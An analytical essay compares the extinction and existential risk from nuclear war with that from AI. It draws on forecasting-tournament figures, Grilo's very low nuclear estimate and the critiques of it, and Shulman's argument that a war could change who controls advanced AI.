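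These forecasts also show how much moral weight is needed to justify the ranking. Suppose a catastrophe short of extinction kills 30% of people on average, whichever technology causes it. The average share of humanity killed by 2100, weighted by probability, is then as follows.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1.3% (about 100 million people) | 2.8% (about 230 million) |
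| AI | 0.9% (about 75 million people) | 5.7% (about 470 million) |

Somebody who cares only about deaths and trusts the superforecasters should therefore worry more about nuclear war. To rank AI first on the same forecasts, they would have to count extinction as a little more than twice as bad as the deaths alone, or about three and a half times as bad if the smaller catastrophes killed 50% of people on average. Parfit's argument would justify a multiple in the millions, far more than this ranking requires. Someone who thinks losing the future is about as bad as the deaths of billions, or somewhat worse, could still rank AI first. On the experts' forecasts, AI comes first even if only the deaths matter.

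So a good deal depends on whether to believe the specialists or the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of argument didn't materially change either side's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. In any case, skill at forecasting three years ahead is limited evidence of skill at forecasting to 2100.

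The two groups were just as far apart on extinction from all causes. The median expert put the probability at 6% by 2100 and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so both groups' AI forecasts are old.

### Six in a trillion

Grilo argued in 2024 that even the superforecasters had greatly exaggerated the risk of extinction from nuclear war. His own estimate is about 6 in a trillion per year, some 600,000 times lower than theirs for the years to 2050. He started by multiplying three numbers:

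1. a 1.31% chance each year that somebody explodes a nuclear weapon in war, taken from a public forecast of 29% before 2050
2. a 4.22% chance that the war then leaves the world unable to produce enough food, taken from a million simulated wars with varying numbers of warheads, targets and amounts of soot
3. a one-in-a-million chance that a food shortage of that kind kills everyone.

The product is about 5.5 in 10 billion. Grilo also fitted statistical curves to the death tolls of past wars, which gave an annual chance of about 6 in 100 trillion that a war would cause extinction. He then took the geometric mean of the two results (the square root of their product).

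The third number has the least support. Grilo chose it because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. A commenter objected that how long species last in general is little guide to how they fare in a famine. Grilo replied that people would be in a similar position to an ordinary mammal only when short of food. But an average lifespan still doesn't give the chance of surviving a particular disaster. Luke Oman's informal odds for the worst nuclear winter are 10 to 100 times higher, though Grilo's threshold is a milder winter, with 84 teragrams of soot.

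Another critic asked whether anyone could make 170 billion independent predictions at this level of confidence and be wrong only once. His example was a program that should print random digits but prints two hundred zeros. The chance of this by luck is 1 in 10²⁰⁰, but the real chance is far higher because programs have bugs. When a model gives a tiny probability, nearly all the risk may lie in the possibility that the model is wrong. Banks learned this in 2008, when defaults hit mortgage securities they had modeled as almost perfectly safe.

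Grilo answered that uncertainty can also mean the true risk is lower, and that for the superforecasters to be right, his model would have to miss 99.9998% of the danger. He also suspects that people overestimate the probability of very rare events because they are used to probabilities between 1% and 99%. This is a fair criticism of the tournament, and there is very little evidence that anyone can forecast such events.

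But the critics have the stronger case about Grilo's own figure. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model omits something important, and that the true annual risk in that case is one in a million. That possibility alone contributes 1 in 10 billion, about 17 times Grilo's total. Using the geometric mean of his two models makes the problem worse, because it lets a very low estimate pull down a higher one. If each model had an even chance of being right, the correct answer would be their ordinary average, which is 47 times higher. And an annual risk of 6 in 100 trillion means one such war in about 16 trillion years, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. A few centuries of wars, nearly all of them fought without nuclear weapons, are too little evidence for such a low estimate.

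Grilo's ranking doesn't depend on this precision. If we drop the record of past wars and use Oman's highest odds for the third step, the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war rises to about 1 in 18 million. Grilo's estimate for AI, 1 in 100,000 per year, is still about 180 times higher. But he calls that estimate a guess. He took the extinction risk implied by the same mammal lifespans and multiplied it by ten for reasons particular to AI. When he claims that AI is 1.7 million times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, he is therefore comparing a guess with a nuclear estimate that is almost certainly too low.

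### A war that changes who builds AI

Carl Shulman agreed with Grilo that today's weapons pose a low risk of direct extinction. He also thinks Ord's nuclear figure is too high, and he would judge plans to feed neutral countries after a war mainly by the lives they save. But he objected that asking only about direct extinction leaves out most of the existential risk from nuclear war, because a war could make other disasters more likely.

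Shulman's main example is a war with Russia that destroys most of the economies of NATO countries, along with their supply of computer chips. China might then dominate the world while somebody was building AI more capable than people, and one dictator's values might become permanent. Shulman also mentions the loss of international cooperation, and of features of liberal democracy that owe a lot to luck and might not return. An all-out war could also wreck the defences against biological weapons and lead a government to release hidden stocks of them. Grilo asked for evidence of this last danger. The Soviet Union's development of biological weapons for use in such a war is some evidence, but it doesn't show how likely their use would be.

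None of these routes requires a severe nuclear winter, so the dispute about soot hardly affects them. They also don't require anyone to kill the last survivors. A war that left billions alive could still do permanent damage if it changed who controlled advanced AI and under what institutions.

How far this narrows the gap depends on how much a war would raise the chance of permanent disaster. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%. If one raised the chance of permanent disaster by 8 percentage points, the indirect risk would be 0.32%. Adding the direct risk of 0.074% gives about 0.39%, slightly more than their 0.38% for extinction from AI. With the experts' figures, the increase would have to be about 31 points to close the gap. On either group's forecasts, the nuclear risk can't be as high as Ord's 10% for AI, because the chance of a nuclear catastrophe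 is itself below 10%.

This comparison somewhat overstates nuclear risk relative to AI risk, because it counts permanent dictatorship for nuclear war but only extinction for AI. Some disasters would also count under both risks. If a nuclear war led to a dictatorship that AI made permanent, preventing either the war or the misuse of AI would have prevented that outcome.

A nuclear war could also reduce the risk from AI. If it destroyed the most advanced chip factories, it might delay powerful AI for years, and researchers might use the time to make it safer. Frightened governments might instead build it in secret and take more risks. Grilo also suggested that the United States might attack China rather than let it become the dominant power. He complained that hardly anyone had studied how much it matters which country builds advanced AI first, and said he wouldn't be surprised if the chance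 of a nuclear war causing this kind of permanent AI regime was below 1 in 100 million this century. Shulman thought the danger was not remote. Grilo's figure has the same weakness as 6 in a trillion, since it leaves almost no room for error on a subject he says has barely been studied.

Grilo and Shulman disagreed less about where to spend money. Grilo thought it would be a suspicious coincidence if the projects that best reduced deaths in a nuclear war were also the best protection against permanent dictatorship, and he would rather work on AI directly. Shulman said he had favoured giving nuclear risk less than 1% of what he would give to AI, excluding nuclear work that bears on AI. He made an exception for unusually cheap ways to make nuclear war itself less likely, but thought these were extremely scarce.
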